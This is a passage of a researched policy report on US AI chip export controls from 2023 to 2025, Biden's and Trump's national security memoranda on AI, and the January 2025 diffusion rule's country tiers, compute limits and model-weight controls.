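BIS had also learned that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China, so the October 2023 rule extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. BIS presumes denial of applications for countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. For the rest, it presumes approval unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is based in China or another embargoed country.

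In CSET's examples, BIS would probably refuse a licence to send H100s to a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, but probably approve one for a Saudi subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud. The parent's location matters even in friendly countries such as Germany, where a German company can buy H100s for domestic use without a licence but a subsidiary of China's Tencent needs one. According to CSET, BIS had never before used the location of a buyer's headquarters in this way to prevent circumvention. The test applies to buying chips, so Chinese companies could still rent them from foreign cloud providers.

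BIS also added two Chinese AI chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads, and their subsidiaries to the Entity List, for a total of 13 entries. Foundries needed a licence to make chips for them, regardless of the chips' performance. The equipment rule issued the same day covered more types of machine and extended the licence requirement to the other embargoed countries.

### December 2024: memory and machines

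A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips can try to make its own, but it still needs high-bandwidth memory, almost all of which came from three South Korean and American suppliers. The law firm Thompson Hine calls this memory critical to training and inference at scale. In December 2024 BIS began to require a licence to send China memory stacks with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of area. Every type of high-bandwidth memory then in production exceeded that limit. The control also covers memory made abroad with American technology, but it exempts some shipments to American and allied-owned companies operating in China.

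Chinese companies had reportedly been stockpiling Samsung's memory since at least August. The control also covers only separate memory stacks. Once a manufacturer has packaged the memory with a processor, the processor's limits apply instead. A Chinese chip designer could no longer buy the memory for its own chips, but anyone not on a restricted list could still buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of it.

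The rest of the package dealt mainly with manufacturing. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) lists 24 newly controlled types of equipment and three types of software tool. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List and changed 14 existing entries, according to Alston & Bird (2024). Exporters had asked BIS to list more organisations by name. Under the 2022 rule, the restrictions on a sale depended on what a fab produced, which a supplier may not know. If the fab is on the Entity List, the supplier doesn't need to find out.

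The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that China had responded to earlier restrictions by funding its own toolmakers and building more plants to serve as alternative suppliers. Some of the new listings were therefore meant to hinder production of advanced chips, and others production of chipmaking machines.

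BIS also created two new versions of the foreign direct product rule. One covers certain chip-making equipment bound for China and other embargoed countries, and the other covers a wider range of equipment bound for 16 organisations on the Entity List. Both apply to foreign machines that are made with American technology or contain a chip made with it. Since modern chip-making machines contain chips, and American tools help make nearly all chips, BIS could claim authority over almost any such machine in the world.

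BIS did not use all of that authority. It exempted equipment shipped from Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries, but not from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. The exemption avoided a direct conflict with Japan and the Netherlands, the two allies whose cooperation the United States most needed, and left their governments to decide whether to control the same machines.

By now BIS was describing its aims in terms closer to Sullivan's. When a company quoted his sentence about "as large of a lead as possible" in its 2023 comments, BIS answered that the controls were consistent with the policy he described. In 2024, Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* summarised the aims as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its effort to build a domestic chip industry. BIS still gave military and human-rights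 reasons as the legal grounds, but it also complained that China's drive for self-sufficiency harmed US and allied technological leadership. That complaint comes close to treating the lead as worth protecting for its own sake.

### The TSMC dies in Huawei's processors

TSMC had been barred from making chips for Huawei since 2020. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a TSMC-made die inside. TSMC traced the design to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. It stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

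BIS had foreseen this kind of problem. Foundries have no tool for working out a chip's TPP or density from the design files, so they mostly rely on what customers tell them. In October 2023, BIS therefore gave foundries a warning sign to look for. If a Chinese customer's product will contain more than 50 billion transistors (the A100 has 54 billion) and high-bandwidth memory, the foundry must investigate before making it. CSET thought this had probably made evasion significantly harder.

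The Huawei dies suggest that CSET was too optimistic, though TSMC may have made some of them before the warning sign took effect. A foundry often makes only the die, and another company may later join several dies and add the memory. A dishonest customer can therefore tell the foundry that the final product is harmless, and the foundry may see nothing that contradicts this.

In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List and reversed the burden of proof. As Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions on AI Technologies* (2025) explains, foundries and packaging companies must now presume that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a restricted data-centre chip. They can overcome the presumption in three ways:

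- BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer counts as authorised because it is based in Taiwan or certain friendly countries and gives the foundry the required information.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and attests to the transistor count and whether the chip contains high-bandwidth memory.
- A packaging company approved by BIS does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

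A Chinese designer can still have an ordinary phone chip made in Taiwan, but someone BIS trusts has to examine the finished product and attest that it is within the limit of 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. BIS had never scheduled increases in its performance limits. It did so for transistors perhaps because ordinary chips also gain them every year and it did not want to end up restricting phones.

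### A flaw in the limits or planned updating?

Nvidia could redesign a chip much faster than BIS could revise a rule. It announced the A800 a month after the first limits and could sell it for almost a year. The H20 became public within a month of the second limits and stayed legal until April 2025, when the Trump administration imposed a licence requirement that it later eased. For most of this period, Chinese companies could buy chips that Nvidia designed to fall just under the limits then in force.

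Officials had never presented the first limits as final. BIS wrote in October 2023 that it would keep reviewing the controls, including numerical limits that "over time may need to be reevaluated", and CSET reported that the administration expected to update them every year. The results partly support this approach. Before October 2023, the fastest Nvidia chip that China could freely buy matched the H100's processing speed. Afterwards the fastest was the H20, with 15% of that speed, and Nvidia's B200 of 2024 was 15 times as fast as the H20. The 2022 limits had enforced a widening gap only in link speed, but the 2023 limits also enforced one in processing speed, which is much closer to what Sullivan had announced.

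However, planned updating doesn't explain why the first rule didn't cover the H800. No new technology made link speed less important between the two rules. The first rule required a licence only if a chip reached both limits. If reaching either had been enough, as with the TPP and density limits of 2023, the H800 would have needed a licence from the start. This was a mistake, and it gave Chinese developers a year to buy excellent training chips.

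The H20 is a better example of a gap that updating the rules could have closed. In 2023 officials were thinking mainly about training, and memory speed became more important as developers spent more of their computing power on running models. But in December 2024 BIS left the chip limits unchanged, even though it restricted the same kind of memory when sold separately. Raimondo had warned chip designers a year earlier that if they redesigned a chip around a limit to make it useful for AI, she would control it the next day. The government could have acted almost that fast by writing to Nvidia, as it had in August 2022 and October 2023. Officials may have decided that the H20 was too weak to worry about, or that keeping Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia was useful. Either reason fits the promise of a small yard better than the goal of the largest possible lead.

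Some of the problem would remain even with well-chosen limits and quick revisions. Designers can see from a published limit exactly how good a legal chip can be, and a company that designs to it is obeying the law. This does little harm if the limit measures what matters, as the contrast between the H800 and the H20 in training shows. Better limits would not have stopped Huawei from getting dies in the TSMC case, because it was not entitled to them at any performance level.

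Frequent revision also has drawbacks. Buyers who expect tighter rules next year have a reason to stockpile this year, as they did with memory and machines. One company told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed but simplified parts of it anyway, and in 2024 it conceded that narrow controls tend to be more complex than broad ones. Because the administration had promised to restrict only a few things, the rules were harder to follow and sellers had more limits to design around.

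All these limits also applied to each chip or circuit board separately, and BIS had not limited how many H20s a Chinese company could buy.

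## The October 2024 national security memorandum on AI

The chip rules could widen the American lead only by slowing China. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, was mostly about speeding up American AI development. Biden signed it on 24 October 2024, a year after the second round of chip rules. It is a presidential order to the agencies responsible for defence, intelligence, energy, trade and diplomacy. Such an order cannot bind companies or provide new money, which has to come from Congress.

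Biden issued a companion framework on how those agencies could use AI. Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Artificial Intelligence*, presented the new policy to military officers at the National Defense University in Washington the same day. Biden set three objectives:

- The United States must lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- The government must use powerful AI for national security, with appropriate safeguards.
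- It must work with allies and partners on a stable international framework for governing AI.

CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* argues that the memorandum is mainly about frontier models, and that it filled a gap in the case for the 2022 chip controls. Some allies had found the military grounds an incomplete reason for reversing 25 years of trade policy. The memorandum showed them that the White House considered leadership in frontier AI critical in itself. Biden wrote of a need to "preserve and expand" American advantages in AI, which is much closer to Sullivan's goal than the reasons BIS gave in 2022. But he too did not say how large the lead should be, and he did not name China.

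### Talent, electricity and protection from spies

Biden made it a national security priority to let more foreigners with advanced AI skills work in the United States. He told the Departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security to use all their legal powers to attract such people, including chip designers. Sullivan's office had 90 days to convene agencies to look for ways to speed up visas, partly by narrowing the criteria that trigger an extra security check. Fewer checks would bring in engineers sooner but might also let in more spies, and Biden left the agencies to weigh the two. Only Congress could go much further, and Sullivan asked it to provide more green cards for people who earn science and engineering degrees.

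The other shortage was electricity. Sullivan warned that the country risked falling behind unless it added "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of clean power within a few years. CSIS puts the country's generating capacity at 1,250 gigawatts, so adding even 100 would increase it by 8%. Biden asked the White House chief of staff to coordinate faster permits for data centres, power plants, transmission lines and fibre-optic cables. CSIS takes the choice of such a senior official as a sign of how much the White House cared, and the word "coordinate" as an admission that Congress, the states and local governments held most of the authority. Buchanan, who had been Biden's special adviser on AI, said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that China was "just crushing" the United States on energy production.

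Biden also wanted to protect the lead from theft and sabotage. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways a foreign government could disrupt or compromise them. The committee that screens foreign investment was to consider whether a deal would reveal training techniques or other secrets of powerful models. Sullivan said that threats to American AI companies would become a top-tier intelligence priority, with more staff and money, and that agencies would warn the companies promptly.

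CSIS explains that it would make little sense to spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on models that China could steal cheaply. It gives the example of criminals who broke into Nvidia and took chip designs and the passwords of more than 71,000 employees. The chip controls only partly defend against such theft, because someone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can skip the training and needs chips only to run the model.

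### Tests before release

The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute, a small body within the Commerce Department, the government's main contact for companies developing AI. A senior Biden administration official quoted by CSIS called the memorandum a "formal charter" for the institute. Within 180 days, the institute was to test at least two frontier models before their release, if the companies agreed. Its staff would check whether a model could help hackers, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously by itself, or automate the development of other models that could do these things. The National Security Agency would run classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The Energy Department would test for nuclear dangers and complete its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model.

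A company could refuse all of this. If the AI Safety Institute found a serious danger, it could tell the developer and recommend a remedy, but it could not delay the release. The Future of Life Institute is a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Its *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024) welcomed the AI Safety Institute's larger role but called for mandatory requirements.

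### What agencies could not do with AI

Biden's second objective came from a worry that the United States could have the best models and still lose to a country that used its models better. Buchanan recalled that for nearly all his time in the White House, staff could not use commercial AI tools on government computers, even unclassified ones. Biden told agencies to hire more technical staff, share computing power and make it easier for new companies to win contracts.

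The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) set limits on this. It covered all AI in national security systems, not just frontier models, and prohibited agencies from using AI to:

- profile, target or track people solely because they exercise their legal rights, such as free speech;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
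- unlawfully disadvantage people because of ethnicity, sex, religion, disability and similar traits;
- infer people's emotions from data about them, without a lawful and justified reason;
- infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation from biometric data alone;
- estimate civilian casualties before an attack, without rigorous testing and trained human oversight;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
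- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI without a clear warning;
- remove humans from actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

Other uses, such as identifying people in real time by their faces or labelling someone a suspected terrorist, counted as "high impact". An agency could go ahead with these only after weighing their risks and benefits, testing the system in realistic conditions and training its operators. The agency's chief AI officer could waive these safeguards for up to a year at a time if they would seriously impede critical operations.

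Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, wrote in Just Security that most of the prohibitions were very narrow. A ban on targeting people "solely" for their speech forbids little, because an agency can usually find another reason to watch them. Ashley Deeks, a former White House lawyer, noted that agencies had to report to the president or his national security adviser but not to Congress. These are serious weaknesses in rules meant to protect the public. The nuclear ban was much firmer, and three weeks later Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle in Lima.

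The two documents contained dozens of deadlines, including these:

| Days after signing | Date | What was due |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23 November 2024 | A working group on how defence and intelligence agencies buy AI |
| 60 | 23 December 2024 | A chief AI officer and an AI governance board in each agency |
| 90 | 22 January 2025 | The meeting on visas and a review of intelligence priorities |
| 120 | 21 February 2025 | The ability to run classified hacking tests, and a strategy for international AI norms |
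| 180 | 22 April 2025 | Tests of two frontier models, the supply-chain list and the safeguards for high-impact uses |
| 270 | 21 July 2025 | The first annual reports on model tests and on agencies' progress |
| 540 | 17 April 2026 | Guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research |

Biden left office on day 88.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Supporters of a large lead often argue that it makes AI safer, because a country that is far ahead has time to be careful. If American developers were two years ahead of Chinese ones, they could hold back a dangerous model for six months and still be eighteen months ahead. If they were only three months ahead, the same delay would put China three months in front.

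This is correct as arithmetic, but what matters to a company is usually its lead over other American companies. If OpenAI delays a model by six months, it may lose customers to Google long before any Chinese company catches up. Companies could safely use the time a national lead gives them only if somebody made them all wait, and Biden gave nobody that power. The tests he ordered also did not need much of a lead, since a company could wait 30 days for a nuclear evaluation even if China were only a few months behind. A large lead would be most useful if testers found a flaw that took a year to fix.

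Buchanan made a related argument for the chip controls. He said the best argument for a lead in computing power is that "it buys us time", and that a country that wastes it gets "zero points". But he mainly meant time for the armed forces and intelligence agencies to learn to use AI. He compared AI to the tank, which Britain and France invented in the First World War and Germany used better in the Second.

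A lead might also help in negotiations, since a country with little hope of winning has more reason to accept limits. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed that democracies use the chip controls to stay ahead, build a coalition, and then offer their rivals a share of AI's benefits if they stop competing. Labenz told Sullivan on The Cognitive Revolution that this proposal read to him like regime change. Sullivan replied that regime change in China should not be an aim of American policy. He was also sceptical of any grand bargain, because he considers competition a "chronic condition" of the US-China relationship. He preferred a modern version of arms control, in which both countries keep building their capabilities while discussing the dangers they share.

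The history of nuclear arms control may not support the idea that a lead brings agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting nuclear arsenals in 1972, after the Soviets had roughly caught up in missiles. A country that is behind may refuse limits that would keep it behind, and prefer to negotiate once it has caught up.

Biden's text gives the argument some support. He wrote that American technological leadership lets like-minded countries and organisations cooperate against misuse and accidents, and that losing it would "erode safety" worldwide. But he and Sullivan more often argued that safety would help the United States keep its lead. Biden called testing essential to "preserving United States AI leadership". Sullivan said that officials who don't trust a system are slower to use it, and that safety standards had allowed early railways to run faster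 trains. CSIS adds that clear rules reassure civil servants who are afraid of breaking one by accident. This is a sensible case for testing, but the testing is meant to help agencies move faster. Neither man said that the lead would allow the United States to slow down.

### Does declaring a contest make both sides hurry?

A lead gives a country time for caution only if the country feels secure enough to use it. If officials keep warning that the lead is fragile, time spent testing looks like lost time. The country behind also has a reason to skip tests, since it is trying to catch up. Both may then release systems that neither understands well, in which case the lead will not have made anyone safer.

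Much in Sullivan's speech supports this objection. He told the officers that "our lead is not guaranteed" and that they had to deploy AI faster than America's rivals. He closed by promising to "win the competition for the 21st century". Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, wrote in Just Security that such language would not help improve relations with China. The Future of Life Institute cautioned against "a purely competitive approach", because the United States would also need to work with its competitors to govern AI.

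Readers on both sides saw the policy as a contest. Castro (2024), in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, approved of how seriously the administration took the threat of losing the "global AI race". *Biden's memorandum on AI to disrupt cooperation, warn experts* (2024), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called the policy a bid for dominance.

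The memorandum itself combined competition with diplomacy. Biden warned that competitors were "working hard to catch up" and that the government risked losing ground if it did not act with "responsible speed". He also wrote that the country should measure its success by its leadership on international norms as well as its technology, and he asked the State Department for a strategy that included guidance on engaging with competitors. Sullivan pointed out that China had co-sponsored an American resolution on AI at the United Nations, which the General Assembly passed unanimously. This was in 2024, well over a year after the chip controls began, so the contest had not ruled out cooperation. But the resolution was not binding, and agreeing on principles is much easier than agreeing to delay a powerful model.

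It is also hard to show that official statements made anyone hurry. American companies had been racing each other since ChatGPT came out, and China's AI ambitions were older. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall separates the competition with China from the race to build superintelligence, which he describes as humanity's race "against our own creations". He wants the United States to win the competition with China without causing a disaster in the other race, and thinks that confusing the two "invites catastrophe". The distinction is useful, but both involve the same companies, chips and models, so a government that speeds up one will probably speed up the other.

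Labenz asked Sullivan whether the two countries would have to give up seeking strategic dominance to avoid an arms race, especially since data centres are harder to monitor than missile silos. Sullivan replied that he thought some uncertainty was better, for now, than explicit declarations about dominance, and admitted that his answer was "a little bit evasive". That is a reasonable position for a diplomat, but his 2022 statement about keeping "as large of a lead as possible" was quite explicit. With no target size for the lead, officials could always decide it was still too small to risk any delay.

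### From Biden's memorandum to Trump's

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked the October 2023 executive order in which Biden had asked for the memorandum. Days later he signed another order that, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), told officials to end all of Biden's measures regulating advanced AI models. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

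The memorandum nevertheless stayed in force. In mid-2025 Sullivan said the Trump administration had "not discarded" it. But it is unclear how much was done to carry it out, and late that year Buchanan, who had worked on it, told ChinaTalk that he did not know its status.

Trump ended Biden's memorandum on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" it "and associated guidance", which must include the companion framework. As of December 2026, neither of Biden's documents is in force, but the replacement keeps some of their contents.

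| Biden's measure | Trump's replacement |
|---|---|
| Faster visas for foreign AI experts | Nothing on visas; government hiring and training, and a reserve of outside experts |
| Faster permits for data centres and power | A plan for secure government computing facilities |
| Counter-intelligence help for AI companies | Kept, including shared intelligence on threats and help with vetting staff |
| Voluntary tests by the AI Safety Institute | Nothing on the institute; defence and intelligence agencies write their own testing methods |
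| Nine forbidden uses | A ban on using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance |
| International norms for AI | A strategy for working with allies on threats from foreign AI |

Trump set deadlines of 3 September or 3 October 2026 for most of the new tasks. He also told agencies to make sure no company could switch off or alter an AI system the armed forces rely on. The public text does not mention nuclear weapons, though Trump ordered a classified annex as well.

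The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) accuses Biden of imposing "ideological mandates" and encouraging dependence on single suppliers. The second charge fits Biden's memorandum poorly, since he asked for simpler contracts so that the government could choose from a wide range of AI systems. It may be a fairer criticism of what agencies bought.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says Trump pays only "lip service" to civil liberties. Klare, however, thinks the administration is becoming more cautious. These views are compatible because the first two sources compare Trump's policy with Biden's, while Klare compares it with the greater freedom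 Trump first gave AI companies. Three days before replacing the memorandum, Trump set up a voluntary scheme for assessing the hacking abilities of frontier models, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026).

*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change, particularly in holding human commanders responsible for what AI does. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, stresses that testing has moved from a civilian standards body to the security agencies. That matters for the argument about time and safety because an agency that tests a model before buying it protects itself, while the AI Safety Institute was supposed to look for dangers to the public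 before a model was released.

Trump's stated goal for the AI lead was at least as ambitious as Biden's. He promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", though by then he had relaxed some of the chip controls that Sullivan considered essential to keeping a lead.

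## The January 2025 diffusion rule: rationing AI chips worldwide

Biden's earlier chip rules mostly restricted what China and other adversaries could buy. On 13 January 2025, a week before he left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the diffusion rule, which limited how much AI computing power most of the world could buy. It also restricted exports of the most powerful AI models. Companies had until 15 May to comply but never had to, because in May BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and said it would formally rescind it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

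### Chips in third countries

Since October 2023, Chinese-owned buyers had needed a licence to buy H100s wherever they were located. But sellers had to work out who owned the buyer, and in most countries other customers could order any number of H100s without BIS knowing. A reseller could then send the chips on to China. Chinese companies could also rent chips in countries such as Malaysia.

Companies were also planning very large data centres outside the United States and its closest allies. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, which uses data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, projected that Malaysia's data-centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was going to lease 628 of those megawatts. The Emirati AI company G42 and its data-centre business were planning 5,000 megawatts across the Middle East.

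These plans worried officials for two reasons. The more chips a country has, the harder it is to notice that some have gone to China. And even if every chip stayed in the country, a large enough cluster could train a frontier model in a place that might not protect the model from theft. BIS wrote that some risk of theft or diversion exists even when the buyer is trustworthy and the country is an ally. The White House (2025) also argued, on economic grounds, that the United States should not "offshore" the technology.

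Gulf buyers had needed licences since October 2023, but officials had no general policy for very large orders. CSIS reports that the Emirates spent months negotiating deals such as a partnership between Microsoft and G42. In October 2024 BIS began letting data centres apply for advance approval, so they would not need a licence for each shipment. The diffusion rule built a worldwide system around advance approval.

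A month before the rule came out, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington research institute, described a "strategy of control", which would keep the most advanced AI technology within a small group of US allies. BIS adopted part of this strategy. Its rule would let these allies buy chips freely, limit sales to everyone else, and allow larger sales to companies that accepted its security conditions.

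### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to send an AI chip anywhere in the world. It covered the chips that BIS already generally refused to license for China under its 2023 limits on total processing performance (TPP) and density. But it removed or eased the requirement for most buyers, depending on where they and their parent companies were based. Commentators called the resulting groups tiers.

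| Group | Members | Terms for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | Ten EU members (France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Ireland, Sweden, Denmark, Finland); Britain and Norway; Japan, Taiwan and South Korea; Canada, Australia and New Zealand | No limit and usually no licence |
| Middle group | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland and the Emirates | Small orders without a licence, larger ones up to a limit |
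| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others | Presumption of denial, as before |

BIS chose the 18 partners because their governments had taken steps to stop advanced technology from being diverted and their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served the common interests of the United States and its allies. A buyer based in one of these countries had to make a one-time promise not to pass the chips to outsiders or rent them out for training the most powerful models. If the buyer received more than about 16,000 H100s in total, the seller also had to send BIS a copy of the promise.

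BIS made separate exceptions for gaming chips and for chips moving through factories and warehouses, since Nvidia's suppliers assemble and test hardware in many countries outside the partner group.

### How many chips a country could buy

BIS wrote its limits in TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, slightly more than the 15,824 one gets from Nvidia's rounded speed. The limit for each middle-group country, for 2025 to 2027 together, was

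790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s.

BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached this number, then refuse them. Every country in the group had the same limit, so India could buy no more than Iceland. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count toward the limit, nor did chips that had since broken or left the country. A government could get its limit raised by up to 100% if it promised the United States that it would protect the chips.

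A buyer could also order up to 26.9 million TPP in each calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these orders did not count toward the national limit. This exception was for universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses. BIS counted a company together with its ultimate parent, so a large firm could not multiply the allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. But 30 companies with no visible connection could together buy more chips in one year than the entire national limit, and smugglers had used shell companies before.

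Data-centre operators could get many more chips by becoming "validated end users", which required passing BIS's checks and accepting its conditions. A company outside the partner countries could apply for national status, which covered one country at a time. The table compares the allowance for national status with the other limits.

| Buyer | Limit in millions of TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One company's small orders, per year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
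| All licensed buyers in a country, 2025–27 | 790 | 49,900 |
| The same, with the largest possible increase | 1,580 | 99,800 |
| One approved national operator, by the end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| The same operator, by the end of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 269,900 |
| The same operator, in 2027 | 5,064 | 319,900 |

BIS said it estimated how large a cluster developers would need to train the most advanced models in each period, then set the allowances for approved operators "approximately 12 months, or one generation" behind.

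For these operators, BIS returned to something like the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected in 2022. It fixed the lead at one generation and scheduled increases in their limits, so that an approved company in Malaysia could advance with the frontier. Chinese buyers got no such schedule. Middle-group companies without approval didn't get one either, because the national limit stayed the same for three years as the frontier advanced. The administration seems to have wanted the largest possible lead over China and a modest, predictable one over nearly everyone else.

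### Where a cloud company could put its chips

Companies from the United States and the 18 partners could apply for universal status, a single approval to build data centres anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. BIS set no absolute number for them. Instead, it limited how much of a company's total AI computing power, including that of its parents and subsidiaries, could be in certain places:

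- no more than 25% outside the United States and the partner countries;
- no more than 7% in any single country outside that group;
- for American companies, no more than 50% outside the United States.

Suppose an American cloud company with universal status owns 400,000 H100s. It has 240,000 in the United States, 90,000 in partner countries and 70,000 across several middle-group countries. It wants to put 40,000 new ones in Malaysia, where it has none, which would bring its total to 440,000.

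| Test | Calculation | Share | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the United States | 200,000 ÷ 440,000 | 45.5% | 50% |
| Outside the United States and partners | 110,000 ÷ 440,000 | 25% | 25% |
| In Malaysia | 40,000 ÷ 440,000 | 9.1% | 7% |

The plan fails only the last test. The company could reduce the site to about 30,100 chips, which would be 7% of its new total. Or it could keep the site at 40,000 and add 131,400 chips in the United States or partner countries, raising its total to about 571,400. Either way, it would have to tell BIS about the site 180 days before the first chips arrived.

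A Malaysian company could build the same site with national status, because 40,000 H100s were well within the allowance for late 2025. But it would first have to pass a review by four departments, and would probably need an agreement between the Malaysian and American governments. Under one part of the regulation, officials "may" seek such an agreement, but another part made it a condition of eligibility.

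Without national status, the Malaysian company would need ordinary licences, each tied to a purchase order and generally valid for a year. The site would then use up 80% of Malaysia's allocation through 2027, leaving about 9,900 chips for other unapproved buyers to share, in addition to their small orders.

Chips for approved operators did not count towards the national limit, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains. The limit therefore mainly rationed chips to companies the bureau had not checked. Malaysia, for example, could end up with far more than 50,000 H100s if approved companies owned most of them.

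### Closed models above 10^26 operations

BIS also wanted to protect the models trained on these chips. Anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them endlessly and remove the safeguards that stop the model from, for example, helping someone make a chemical weapon.

The rule required a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose weights had not been published) trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS used training compute because it is a reasonable proxy for what a model can do, and because developers decide on it before training starts. BIS thought controls on models below the threshold would be useless, since their weights were already in many countries and foreign developers could make similar models.

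A large training run typically uses perhaps 40% of an H100's top speed. At that rate, 50,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in about 58 days, while 1,700 would need nearly five years. A buyer using only small orders for one year therefore could not compete at the frontier. But a country's whole allocation, installed in one place, could train a model at the threshold, so BIS also prohibited approved operators from training such a model without permission in a middle-group country or for a customer based outside the partner group.

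BIS would normally refuse to let model weights go to companies based outside the United States and partner countries. Companies based in those countries could share weights freely with one another and store them in any country except Macau and those under an arms embargo, if the data centre met the security conditions. BIS used another version of the foreign direct product rule to extend the control to models trained abroad on American-designed chips. BIS did not restrict ordinary use of a model over the internet, so a customer in Brazil could still use a frontier chatbot running in Texas.

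The rule exempted published, or "open", weights. BIS knew of no open model above the threshold and judged that the benefits of open models, including their use in safety research, outweighed the risks for the time being. Developers could also give an open model a limited amount of further training without bringing it under the rule.

Another exemption could raise the threshold. If someone published a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, closed models trained with less computation than it would take to match it would no longer need a licence, because anyone who might steal a closed model could download the open one instead. This is sensible, but it also meant that a Chinese laboratory could relax an American export control by publishing a very good model. CSIS saw a further incentive to publish, since developers in the middle group could escape the control by doing so. It doubted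 that many would manage this, because they would have to rent the chips and convince the owner in advance that they would publish the model.

### The security conditions

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) set detailed conditions for approved operators. Their data centres had to meet the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to check them every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Operators needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an alarm system with a response within 15 minutes. People who had worked for the Chinese government or armed forces could not enter unescorted. Operators also had to report twice a year how many chips they had and where.

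Under one condition, if a connection to the machines holding a controlled model was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator could provide access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a one-terabyte model, the condition would apply to any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes a second. A thief who got in would then have to send data out slowly for months, which gives the operator a good chance of noticing.

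Operators also had to show that they no longer depended on Chinese AI chips or advanced networking equipment, and to disclose joint ventures with Chinese companies and all but the smallest Chinese investments. CSIS points out that many middle-group operators had bought Chinese networking equipment because it was cheap, so replacing it would cost them far more than it would cost an American cloud company.

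### A more complete denial and a bargain

The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) treats the rule as a compromise between spreading American AI and keeping physical control of it.

The rule addressed routes to advanced chips that earlier controls had left open to China. A reseller could no longer place a large order in a country where such orders received no scrutiny, and a Chinese developer could no longer get an approved data centre abroad to train a frontier model for it. CSIS adds that limits on the total number of chips would leave fewer spare ones for smugglers, which matters because the United States cannot inspect every data centre in the world. CNAS (2025) supported these aims in April, calling compute America's "most defensible advantage" and smuggling a threat to it.

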